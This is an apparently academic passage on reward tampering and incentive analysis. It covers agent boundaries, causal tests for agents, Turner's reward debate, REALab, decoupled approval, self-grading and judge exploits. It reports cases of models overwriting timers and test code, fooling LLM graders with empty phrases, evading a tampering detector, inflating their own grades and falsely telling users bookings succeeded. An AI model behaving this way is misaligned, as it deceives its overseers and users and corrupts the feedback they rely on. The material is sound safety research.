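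Abel and colleagues argue philosophically that these choices are arbitrary, and leave a formal proof to later work. "Arbitrary" seems too strong when the observer has a definite purpose. An engineer who wants to know which parts of the warehouse to lock needs a boundary that puts everything the robot might alter on the outside, and some boundaries do this better than others. Abel and colleagues mention one way to choose, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle of treating a system as an agent when that is the most useful way to understand it.

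### An agent that predicts its own actions

A theorist could try to avoid the boundary by having the agent model its own actions as ordinary events in the world. Hutter's AIXI instead treats its actions as inputs from outside the world and predicts only the observations and rewards that follow them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant called joint AIXI, which predicts actions, observations and rewards as a single sequence.

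AIXI gives more weight to hypotheses that have correctly predicted its observations and rewards, and Joint AIXI also counts how well they have predicted its actions. Even an action that Joint AIXI is only considering shifts these weights, so it treats its own choices as evidence about what kind of world it is in.

Wyeth and Hutter examine a very simple world in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 at each step and the environment returns the same digit as the reward. AIXI's usual predictor learns this pattern, but they prove that the joint predictor fails to learn it on some sequence of actions. Along that sequence, the predicted probability that the next reward will match the latest action does not converge to 1, and the predicted probability of the whole sequence of rewards shrinks to zero.

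Rescaling the joint predictor's probabilities for the next digit so that they add up to 1 repairs this failure for deterministic environments. Without rescaling, they can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs the predictor considers might stop without producing another digit. With it, the predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether a similar result holds for environments with randomness.

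The proof shows that some of AIXI's mathematical guarantees depend on its separation from its environment, so a theorist who removes that separation has to find new ones. It doesn't show that joint AIXI would misunderstand a real reward channel. No program can compute the troublesome sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them. Joint AIXI might never choose those actions itself, and they don't know whether it would behave well in ordinary worlds.

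Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study a related kind of agent that also predicts its own actions. They show that its predictions converge on the truth if its initial hypotheses include the true one, which has to describe the agent as well as its surroundings. They also construct agents that meet this condition, though only as mathematical ideals.

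### A test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) keeps the line between agent and environment but offers a way to check it by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A profit-maximizing firm would change what it charges if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly may block the flow as well as anything could, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

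Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the opposite way otherwise. There is cheese in the right square with probability $q = 0.9$, and otherwise in the left one. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese either by arriving on the right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

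$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.$$

Choosing left gives it a chance of 0.3. Changing either probability can reverse the best choice:

| Chance of moving as intended ($p$) | Chance that the cheese is on the right ($q$) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

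The ordinary diagram of this problem is

> choice → position → cheese

Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each of the three: the mouse's decision rule for its choice, the slipperiness $p$ for its position, and the cheese's location $q$ for its success. Causal models usually assume that mechanisms don't affect one another, but here they do, because a mouse that knows about a change in $p$ or $q$ will change its decision rule. Arrows therefore run from $p$ and $q$ to the decision rule, against the direction of the ordinary arrows.

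To find these arrows, an experimenter has to distinguish two kinds of intervention. Suppose the mouse plays many rounds and can learn from earlier ones. The first kind, such as carrying the trained mouse to the left square in a single round, sets its position without giving it a chance to adapt. The second kind changes a mechanism, such as the ice, for every round. The experimenter then waits for the mouse's behavior to settle and observes its decision rule. Changing one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed shows which mechanisms the rule responds to.

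The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but only the cheese matters to it for its own sake. The experimenter can establish this by making a variable ignore its usual causes in every round, again with the mouse's knowledge:

| What the experimenter varies | Link that the experimenter cuts | Does the mouse adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| The cheese's location | None | Yes |
| The ice | From position to cheese | No, because its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese |
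| The cheese's location | From choice to position | No, because its choice no longer affects anything |

A variable is a utility if the decision rule still responds to its mechanism after the experimenter cuts all the variable's effects on other variables. Getting the cheese meets this condition trivially, since it has no effects in the diagram. The mouse's position doesn't meet it, so it is only a means. A variable is a decision if its mechanism responds to a utility's mechanism even when the utility's effects are cut, but stops responding when the variable's own effects are cut. The mouse's choice meets this condition.

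Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions. The experimenter must be able to set each mechanism freely, and agents must know about these changes, always choose the best option, and not switch between equally good options without a reason. The procedure can fail when agents' goals overlap. For instance, if a person and a robot share one utility, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It also misses an agent whose choices affect its own utility only by changing how another agent decides.

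### An actor and a critic

Some learning systems contain parts that each pass this test. In an actor-critic system, the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses an action. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as wanting the highest estimate and the critic as wanting accurate ones. If the actor chooses action $A$ and the critic's estimate for it is $Y = Q(A)$, the actor's utility is $Y$. The critic's utility is

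$$W = -(R - Y)^2,$$

where $R$ is the reward that arrives.

If the warehouse robot works this way and can reach its register, the critic learns that packing earns 8 and overwriting the counter earns 10. The actor chooses to overwrite because that has the higher estimate. The actor and critic together have the obvious motive to tamper, but neither has it alone. The critic's utility is 0 whenever its estimate is right, whether the robot packs or overwrites. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate, which the register can't affect until the critic next learns from it.

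A modeler can miss it by treating the critic as the only agent and the actor as an ordinary part of the environment:

> critic's estimates → estimate for the chosen action → critic's accuracy
>
> actor's action → state → reward → critic's accuracy

The critic's decision affects the critic's utility along the upper path, which contains neither the state nor the reward. By the path test, the critic therefore has no incentive to influence either one, although the system as a whole is clearly trying to influence both. According to Kenton and colleagues, the researcher Paul Christiano used this apparently reasonable diagram in 2019 to question whether influence diagrams are reliable for incentive analysis.

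The experimental procedure avoids the mistake because it identifies the actor as a second agent. The actor's decision rule changes when the critic's does, and the critic's changes when the effects of actions change. But the path test covers only a single agent, so it can't determine incentives from the correct two-agent diagram. Kenton and colleagues say researchers would need a new concept for the influence two agents exert together.

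A coarser diagram solves the immediate problem. It drops the critic's internal quantities and treats the system as one agent:

> action → state → reward

The path test now flags both the state and the reward. Splitting the agent too finely hides the incentive here, whereas merging variables in the earlier warehouse models hid the part of the environment that the robot might change. For an actor-critic robot, the most useful diagram merges the actor with the critic but keeps the boxes separate from the counter's setting.

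### One graph with two verdicts

Even a diagram with a single, correctly identified agent can mislead if its mechanisms depend on one another. The redesigned recommender system discussed earlier is rewarded for the clicks that a user model predicts, and the path test finds no incentive for it to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues argue that whether this result is right depends on how the engineers obtained the user model.

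Suppose that calm posts get 6 clicks from a typical user. Provocative posts get only 4 from the same user at first, but they change the user's opinions, and after that they get 9.

| How the engineers obtained the model | Predicted clicks, calm posts | Predicted clicks, provocative posts | What the system shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| It predicts how the user would respond with unchanged opinions | 6 | 4 | Calm posts |
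| It learned from records of past clicks | 6 | 9 | Provocative posts |

The records come from people whose opinions had already shifted as they read, so a model that fits the records also reflects the shift. The graph is the same in both cases because this user's later opinions never enter the calculation. But in the second case, the rule that predicts clicks from posts depends on how people's opinions respond to posts. If people became harder to sway, a newly trained model would predict 4 clicks for provocative posts, and the system would switch to calm ones. The system therefore adapts to how its posts change opinions, which is Kenton and colleagues' test for goal-directed influence.

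"Discovering Agents" concludes that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when the mechanism of each non-decision variable is unaffected by other mechanisms. This condition is often reasonable for physical parts of a model. In the paper's example of a mouse looking for cheese on ice, the slipperiness of the ice doesn't depend on where the cheese is placed. The condition is much less safe to assume for a reward function trained on data.

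Suppose the warehouse engineers stop using the register and instead reward the robot with a program that predicts the register's reading from video of each shift. They train the program on last year's videos and readings. In some of those shifts, robots overwrote their registers, so the program has learned to predict a reading of 10 when a robot reaches for its register. The register no longer has any path to the reward, so it passes the path test. But the robot still gets a reward of 10 for making the movements it would use to overwrite the register, even if the engineers have since made the register read-only.

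### Leaving out the true utility

The test for agents can classify only the variables a modeler has included. If the true utility is missing from the model, the test labels its direct causes as utilities. If a decision is missing, the test labels the variables it directly affects as decisions. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory that builds the thermometer, and a reading that may or may not be correct.

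| Variables in the model | Labeled as the decision | Labeled as the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Each model is a fair description at its own level. Someone decided to make a certain kind of thermometer, and the designer wanted the blueprint to produce it. The differences between the models are harmless for thermometers.

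The choice of variables matters more for a reward channel, where the question is often which variable the agent is pursuing. Take the split model of the warehouse, in which the boxes packed and the counter's setting both affect the reward, and suppose the modeler leaves out the reward. The robot can pack 8 boxes or set the counter to 10, so it overwrites the counter. A retrained robot would pack instead if a new conveyor let it pack 12 boxes in a shift, or if overwriting could only set the counter to 7. The robot therefore adapts to the mechanisms of both variables, and neither has any further effects in the model that an experimenter could cut. As a result, the procedure labels both the boxes and the counter's setting as utilities, as if the robot cared about each for its own sake.

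Adding the reward to the model corrects this. The experimenter can fix the reward at the same value in every shift, whatever happens to the boxes or the counter. The robot then stops adapting to either, which shows that both were only means to the reward.

A modeler who records only the robot's actions and the boxes would get a more reassuring but more dangerous result. The robot packs more when packing is better rewarded, so the procedure labels the boxes as the robot's utility. The experiment would seem to confirm that the robot has the goal its designers intended, because the model contains no other variable the robot could be pursuing.

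The same problem arises further along the channel. The model's last variable will look like the utility, whether it is the register's reading or the number in the learner's memory. Cohen's paper test has a similar limit, since an agent can tell the screen from the camera only by making them differ. A modeler should therefore extend the diagram to the value that the training algorithm uses before trusting the label "utility".

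### Training processes and frozen policies

Retraining the robot after each change also raises the question of whether "the robot" includes the process that trains it. Kenton and colleagues use a thermostat as an example. If someone replaces a room's heater with a device that cools, the existing thermostat will still turn the device on when the room gets cold. It doesn't adapt, so by their definition it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

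Most trained policies resemble the thermostat. Suppose training has taught the warehouse robot to overwrite its counter. The company then freezes the policy, so that it no longer learns, and makes the register read-only. The frozen policy keeps trying to write 10 and earns 0 each shift. If the company retrains the robot, overwriting earns 0 and packing earns 8, so the new policy packs. Only the training process adapts to the change in the register.

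An influence diagram of the warehouse therefore describes what training tends to produce in a given environment. It is less reliable for predicting what a trained policy will do after the environment changes. If an engineer locks the register but leaves the old policy running, the behavior may continue even though the incentive is gone.

The distinction is less clear for language models. A model with frozen weights can change its behavior after reading in its instructions that a tool now works differently. We can describe this as adaptation or as a fixed rule applied to a new input, which is the kind of choice Abel and colleagues have in mind. If it counts as adaptation, the frozen model may itself be an agent, with a utility different from that of the process that trained it.

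### Whether a trained policy pursues reward

Training adjusts the policy toward whatever raises reward, so reward is the training process's utility. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that the trained policy will generally not have reward as its main goal. On this view, reward reshapes the policy by strengthening the computations that led to it. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In the warehouse, a reward-optimizing robot would choose a counter reading of 10 with no boxes packed over a reading of 0 with eight boxes packed.

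Turner's example is a robot that receives reward when a person presses a button after it puts trash in a can. At that moment the robot is probably processing information about trash, cans and how to grip things, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn that the button produces its reward. Pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press it, but its training has given it no reason to want that. Turner answers the objection that the robot could in principle have been thinking about reward all along by pointing out that it could equally have been thinking about the room's blue wall, and nobody expects it to pursue blue walls.

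This argument is consistent with the path test. If the warehouse register is writable, overwriting it is the best policy by the standard of the training process. But if the robot never tries overwriting during training, it can't receive reward for it, and the learned policy may pack boxes indefinitely. Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy don't rule this out, because they rely on conditions, such as very thorough exploration, that real robots don't meet.

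Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If the robot earns points exactly when it packs boxes, training favors robots that pursue boxes as much as robots that pursue points. This argument is convincing as long as boxes and points go together throughout training. But if the robot can reach its register during training and tries overwriting it, it earns more points than it would by packing, so training favors overwriting regardless of what the robot pursued at first.

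Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what pressing it would do. Turner expects that an agent that cares about clearing trash will then refuse to press it, because pressing it would turn the agent into one that no longer clears trash. Like the TI-considering agents described earlier, a robot that refused to wirehead for this reason might also refuse to let its designers change its goals.

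Turner later specified that the argument concerns methods such as PPO that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model of the world, and accepts that AIXI would take control of its reward because it maximizes reward explicitly. The online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern sees many more exceptions and considers reward to be the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

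In a follow-up post, *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner acknowledges that language models raise a further difficulty. Turner originally assumed that an agent learns about trash long before it learns about reward, but a language model has read about reward, graders and reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins. If it thinks about reward from the start, training can strengthen those thoughts like any others. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

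The evidence on tampering is mixed. Turner cites an experiment by Denison's team in which a model edited its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But a model that Qi and colleagues trained on deliberately hackable environments was willing to tamper. Their result shows that such training can produce a reward seeker, but it doesn't show that ordinary training usually does.

Turner also distinguishes pursuing the reward signal from finding unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers to a program's tests into the program. Most reported cases are of the second kind. One reply to the follow-up post accepts the distinction but points out that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to want to "solve the task" in a sense that includes tampering with test code, which is closer to reward than to what people intended. Another reply mentions a model that was supposed to make a function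 run faster and instead overwrote the timer to return zero. The model tampered with the reward function if the timer is part of that function, but falsified a measurement if the timer is an input, like a camera. Whether the case counts against Turner therefore depends partly on where the modeler splits the reward channel.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, test trained models more directly. Their method resembles Kenton and colleagues' test, because they change what a model believes about its grader and check whether its behavior follows. They train two copies of one model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learns that graders reward a certain coding style while the company's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use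 the style $f$:

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the opposite}).$$

For example, if one copy uses the style in 90 percent of its programs and the other in 20 percent, the gap is 70 percentage points. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap near zero, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The gap in the grader's favor grew during reinforcement learning, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed small. The later version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed graders rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool and then could not finish its task without it. To check the method, they measured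 a model that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards. Its average gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results weaken Turner's position for language models, since reinforcement learning made behavior more sensitive to what the grader scores highly. They don't show that the models are reward optimizers in Turner's sense. Writing code in the style the grader scores highest still completes the task, and a model could do this even if it wouldn't give up the task for a higher score.

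The experiment also can't identify the model's final goal. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants approval in order to avoid modification or gain influence later. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, warns that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. If the model actually wants to survive training unchanged, a test that varies only its beliefs about graders and other authorities will make the grader's approval look like the goal, just as leaving the reward out of the warehouse model makes the boxes look like the robot's goal.

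## Human and model graders as part of the channel

The warehouse robot has to make a special movement to reach its register, because the register sits apart from the boxes. An agent needs no such movement when the carrier of reward is a person or a language model that reads what the agent writes. Suppose the robot writes a report at the end of each shift, and a manager grades it from 0 to 10, with the grade becoming the reward. Writing the report is part of the robot's job, but it also affects the manager who sets the reward.

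*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) lists several factors that make tampering likely, including overlap between what an agent must influence to do its task and what determines its feedback. An agent that moves objects can do its task without affecting its human supervisor, but an agent whose task is to talk with the supervisor cannot. The overlap can also be accidental. In one of the paper's examples, a personal assistant enlarges the text on a user's screen, which may also make parts of a satisfaction survey harder to notice and so change the feedback.

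In a diagram, the route is:

> report → manager's judgment → grade

The path test flags the manager's judgment whether the robot is honest or dishonest, because a report can affect its grade only through that judgment. To learn more, the modeler has to decide which variables to include inside the manager.

### Three models of a grader

The simplest model treats the grader as a fixed function from text to score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a model grader's score for a response $y$ as

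$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality, $B$ collects the grader's biases, such as a preference for long answers, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The agent has an incentive to write whatever raises $B$. This is gaming by construction, because the model contains no variable for the grader's rule that an agent could change.

A second model gives the grader a state that the agent can alter. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds this state, $\theta_t$, to the MDP to represent everything that affects a person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. In the paper's example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure at +100. If the reward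 at each step is Bob's rating at the time, three steps of exposure earn $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$, and the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him.

Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences removes this incentive, much as current-reward-function optimization does. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. They also note that the same mathematics could describe influence that most people would welcome, so the model alone can't determine which of Bob's preferences should count.

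The third model treats grades as evidence about fixed preferences, as in direct learning, so the agent wants the grades to be accurate. The designer again has to specify how reliable they are, and Kumar and colleagues point out that many common choices assume the same reliability in every state. These choices don't account for a manager who grades more generously after flattery.

The first two models can predict different behavior. Suppose the manager gives an honest report 8 points. A flattering report that omits useful details gets 7, but makes the manager one point more generous for the rest of a five-shift week. Honest reports all week earn 40 points, while flattery on the first day followed by four honest reports earns $7 + 4 \times 9 = 43$. A modeler who treats the manager as a fixed function sees only the drop from 8 to 7 and predicts honesty.

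| Model of the manager | What the robot maximizes | Predicted incentive | Misleading the manager is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed function | Grades under one unchanging rule | Exploit the rule's errors | Gaming |
| Alterable state | Grades under the rule in force at the time | Make the manager easier to please | Tampering |
| Source of evidence | The manager's fixed preferences | Keep grades informative | Pointless, if the robot models the evidence correctly |

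### Feedback stored in movable blocks

To study tampering in experiments, Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated 3D world without a secure reward channel. A feedback program writes each value to a register made of two blocks, and the agent reads the value as the distance between them along one axis. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks like any other object.

Suppose the first block is at position 0 and the program writes the value 3 by placing the second block at position 3. If the agent moves the second block, it falsifies only one reading, because the program soon repositions that block. If the agent instead drags the first block to −10, the reading becomes 13. Every later reading is also 10 too high, because the program keeps placing the second block relative to the first block's original position. Moving the second block represents a momentary error in a person's feedback,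 while moving the first represents a lasting change in the person's preferences.

In the matching formal model, the agent submits a query $K_t$ at each step, such as "how good would this action be?" The true feedback is $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$, but the agent receives

$$\tilde D_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}),$$

where the corruption function $c$ merges everything that can go wrong between the grader's true opinion and the agent. Kumar and colleagues argue that changing the grader's rule is equivalent to changing its outputs one by one, if the agent receives the same feedback either way. They also assume that $\delta$ is accurate, which excludes gaming. Any false reading in REALab is therefore a fault in the channel and never a mistake by the grader.

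An agent that writes for a reader affects the reader from its first word, whereas agents in REALab can complete their tasks without noticing the registers. When the blocks were too far from the agent's usual route, it didn't explore enough to discover tampering.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used REALab to test a method that breaks the link between an action and the feedback on that action. It relies on approval, a supervisor's judgment of how good an action is once its long-term consequences are taken into account. The agent can therefore pick the action with the highest approval at each step without planning ahead. Training repeats these steps:

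1. The agent observes the current state.
2. It draws two actions independently from its policy, one to take and one to ask about.
3. It takes the first action, which may corrupt the feedback.
4. The supervisor judges the second action, and the agent receives the possibly corrupted answer.
5. The training algorithm makes the second action more or less likely, according to that answer.

Suppose the warehouse supervisor's true approval is 8 for packing and 0 for overwriting, and overwriting adds 10 to the next feedback. The robot currently chooses each action half the time.

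| Action under judgment | True approval | Average feedback, ordinary training | Average feedback, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing | 8 | 8 | 8 + 5 = 13 |
| Overwriting | 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

In ordinary training, overwriting always gets the bonus it produces, so it scores 10 and packing scores 8. With decoupling, the bonus is added half the time regardless of which action the supervisor is judging, so packing keeps its true lead of 8 points.

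This works because the corruption adds the same amount to every answer. Uesato and colleagues assume that

$$c(s, k, d) = d + c_s,$$

so the offset $c_s$ can depend on the state $s$ but not on the query $k$. They prove that, under this assumption, the average training update for one version of their method is the same as it would be without corruption. They consider the assumption too strong for many real settings, because it rules out "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise feedback specifically for queries about themselves. Suppose overwriting adds 20, but only to answers about overwriting. A robot that overwrites half the time would receive an average of 10 for it and 8 for packing, so training would favor overwriting. If it overwrote only a tenth of the time, the average would be 2 and packing would win. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that the method could tolerate such actions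 if they are rare enough.

In the main experiment, an agent collected small apples worth 1 point and could open a door to reach a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the written and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
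| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

Even the agent with a secure reward disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of episodes, presumably by accident. Approval alone accounted for much of the improvement over ordinary reward, because an agent that doesn't plan ahead won't go out of its way to reach a register. The agent still tampered when its path to the apples passed a register, and decoupling reduced this tampering further. The detector worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, but one that had trained against it learned to shift both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

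These results are averages over two training runs, and the "supervisor" was a neural network that had learned the task from secure rewards. Human approval would be less accurate, and people may find it harder to judge actions that nobody took.

Decoupling also offers less protection when the action is a piece of text. A supervisor can judge the proposal "overwrite the counter" while the counter is intact, but can't judge a flattering report without reading it. Sampling the queried report separately from the one the robot sends doesn't help, because the supervisor still reads the flattery in the query. In the formal model, this makes $\delta$ itself wrong, but the method assumes $\delta$ is accurate.

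### Marking part of the world as off limits

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let an agent affect its grader but remove its reason for doing so. The modeler divides the state into an ordinary part and a "delicate" part $Z$, such as a person's political beliefs, for which it is hard to write a reward and which an agent could easily manipulate. The agent then scores each action $a$ by

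$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

the utility that would follow if $a$ had its usual effects on everything except $Z$, while $Z$ developed as it would have under a default action $\bar a$. This cuts every path from the action to utility through $Z$. Farquhar and colleagues show that decoupled approval and current-reward-function optimization can both be seen as versions of this approach.

In one example, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river.

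| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Take the short path | 0 | 10 |
| Barge | 0, and the person falls in | 0 |

An ordinary agent barges the person out of the way and then takes the short path for 10 points. If the modeler marks the person's position as delicate and holds it at "on the path", the short path scores 0 and the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It has no reason to make the person fall in or to prevent it.

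If the modeler doesn't mark the person's position, the agent barges ahead as before. Marking too much is also a mistake. If the path had a gate that the agent was supposed to open and the modeler marked the gate too, the agent would plan as if the gate always stayed shut. Marking the warehouse manager's entire state of mind is an extreme case of this mistake. If the default report would earn a 6, then every report scores 6 and the robot has no reason to write a good one. The modeler has to separate what the manager learns from the report, which should affect the grade, from the manager's mood and standards, which the robot should leave alone, even though a single sentence may contain both flattery and useful information.

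Even correctly marking the delicate state may not be enough. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender system whose users grow fonder of whatever topics they see, and marked the users' preferences as delicate. This slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, while user loyalty, deliberately left unmarked, changed as fast as before. Preferences still drifted somewhat even under random recommendations. The method is safe only if the marked state is stable, meaning that side effects of ordinary behavior are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove this. When the agent acts over several time steps, experiments on the real system also can't measure the required effects without further assumptions, so designers need a simulation or an approximation.

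### Models that grade themselves

When a model grades its own work, the agent and the grader are the same system. In the self-grading experiment described earlier, each action is a pair $(y, g)$ of an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, and the reward is $g$. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* proves that manipulation earns more reward overall than honest work if manipulation always earns the maximum and honest work earns less. An agent that loses reward by working honestly on one step can't make it up later, because constant manipulation already earns the maximum at every step. Self-grading meets both conditions whenever the model's work is imperfect, because the model can give any answer a grade of 1.

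Besides having Llama and Mistral summarize news, the researchers trained them to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to do single-digit arithmetic, with 500 rounds for each task. Grades were most inflated on summaries, the task where quality was hardest to judge. When grades determined the reward, they exceeded measured quality by 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews. When grades had no effect on the reward, the excess was near zero or negative on both of the simpler tasks.

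The models also overrated their summaries when grades had no effect on reward, but part of this overrating may come from the study's quality measure, which scored each summary by its overlap in wording with a reference summary. A good summary in different words scores low on that measure. The comparison between conditions is more reliable because both used the same measure.

A model that grades its own answer is tampering if the modeler gives the grade its own variable, because the model is then setting its reward signal directly. The same behavior is gaming if the answer and grade form a single output that a fixed program scores by reading the number at the end.

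Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, studied a less direct kind of self-grading, in which a model checks its answers against a list of requirements. With a separate, fixed grader, the model can raise its reward only by writing answers that the grader already scores highly. When the same parameters both write and grade the answers, each training update also changes the grader. In their test, the grader came to approve almost everything, and the model's score on an independent test of instruction-following fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent by step 400. They call this "always-yes collapse". If the grader's parameters are a variable, training has tampered with them, even though no single answer did. To stabilize training, Dash and colleagues also trained the grader on labeled examples and penalized it for approving too much.

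Self-grading doesn't always end this way. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) trained Qwen3-32B with itself as the grader and found that its grading did not get worse. In one comparison, the self-graded models scored 0.486 and 0.500, against 0.446 for the baseline. Qwen3-32B graded answers against written rubrics, which may have left it less room to become lenient.

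### Model graders and superficial text

A separate model grader can also fail badly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). Their grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a correct reference answer. The model in training stopped solving problems and wrote only short phrases that would normally introduce a solution, and the grader marked these as correct.

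They then tested other graders with ten responses that contained no solution, such as a lone punctuation mark. On one set of questions from many subjects, the most effective of these responses fooled Qwen2.5-72B 70.5 percent of the time, GPT-4o 28.9 percent and Claude 4 4.1 percent. Sampling several verdicts and taking the majority did not reliably help. Adding 20,000 examples of empty opening sentences to a grader's training data brought the error rate close to zero, but this protects against a known weakness, and an agent trained against the grader may find others.

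Which of a grader's weaknesses a model learns to exploit also depends on how often the model produces answers that exploit them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) multiplies how often a model produces a certain kind of empty answer by how often the grader accepts it. With 256 responses per training step, as in the paper's experiments, a trick that appears in 1 percent of responses and succeeds 90 percent of the time earns about 2.3 rewards per step, while one that appears in 4 percent and succeeds 60 percent of the time earns about 6.1. The model should learn the second trick first, even though the grader is better at catching it.

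The model exploited the grader in 12 of Lyu and colleagues' 36 main runs. This product identified the first trick in all 12, while the grader's error rate alone identified it in 6. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted trick was often the only answer in its group to earn a reward. Their small model almost never produced the tricks by itself, so they had to train it to do so beforehand. Runs without that training showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The path test would flag all of these tricks equally, so it could not have predicted which one the model would use.

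Developers have met similar problems while building models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes models that simulate environments for other AI agents, reports that models hacked their reward by including self-praise in the text the grader read. The developers based part of the reward on fixed rules that a grader's biases couldn't affect, and separated the content being evaluated from the rest of the output. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy collapsed late in training while reward kept rising. Including known answers for 1 percent of the prompts prevented this.

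If the grader is modeled as a fixed function, all of these cases are gaming. A modeler could instead add a variable for the standard the grader applies to each answer. A phrase that makes the grader stop checking correctness would then be tampering, though its effect would end with that evaluation, because a model with frozen parameters starts each one afresh. The effect on a human grader could last longer, because people carry their impressions from one conversation to the next.

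### Training on user approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users, played by language models. The model started out almost entirely well behaved but learned harmful behavior within a few rounds of training. If the users are fixed functions, everything it learned is gaming. Giving the users a state changes some of the verdicts:

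| Setting | What the model learned | Verdict if the user's state is a variable |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | To encourage harmful desires the user already had | Gaming, unless it strengthens the desire |
| Booking a trip | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded | Tampering with the user's beliefs |
| Advice on trying something harmful | To play down the risks, so that the user tries it, enjoys it and rates later replies higher | Tampering with the user's mood |
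| Political questions | To agree strongly with the user's views | Gaming, unless it makes the views more extreme |

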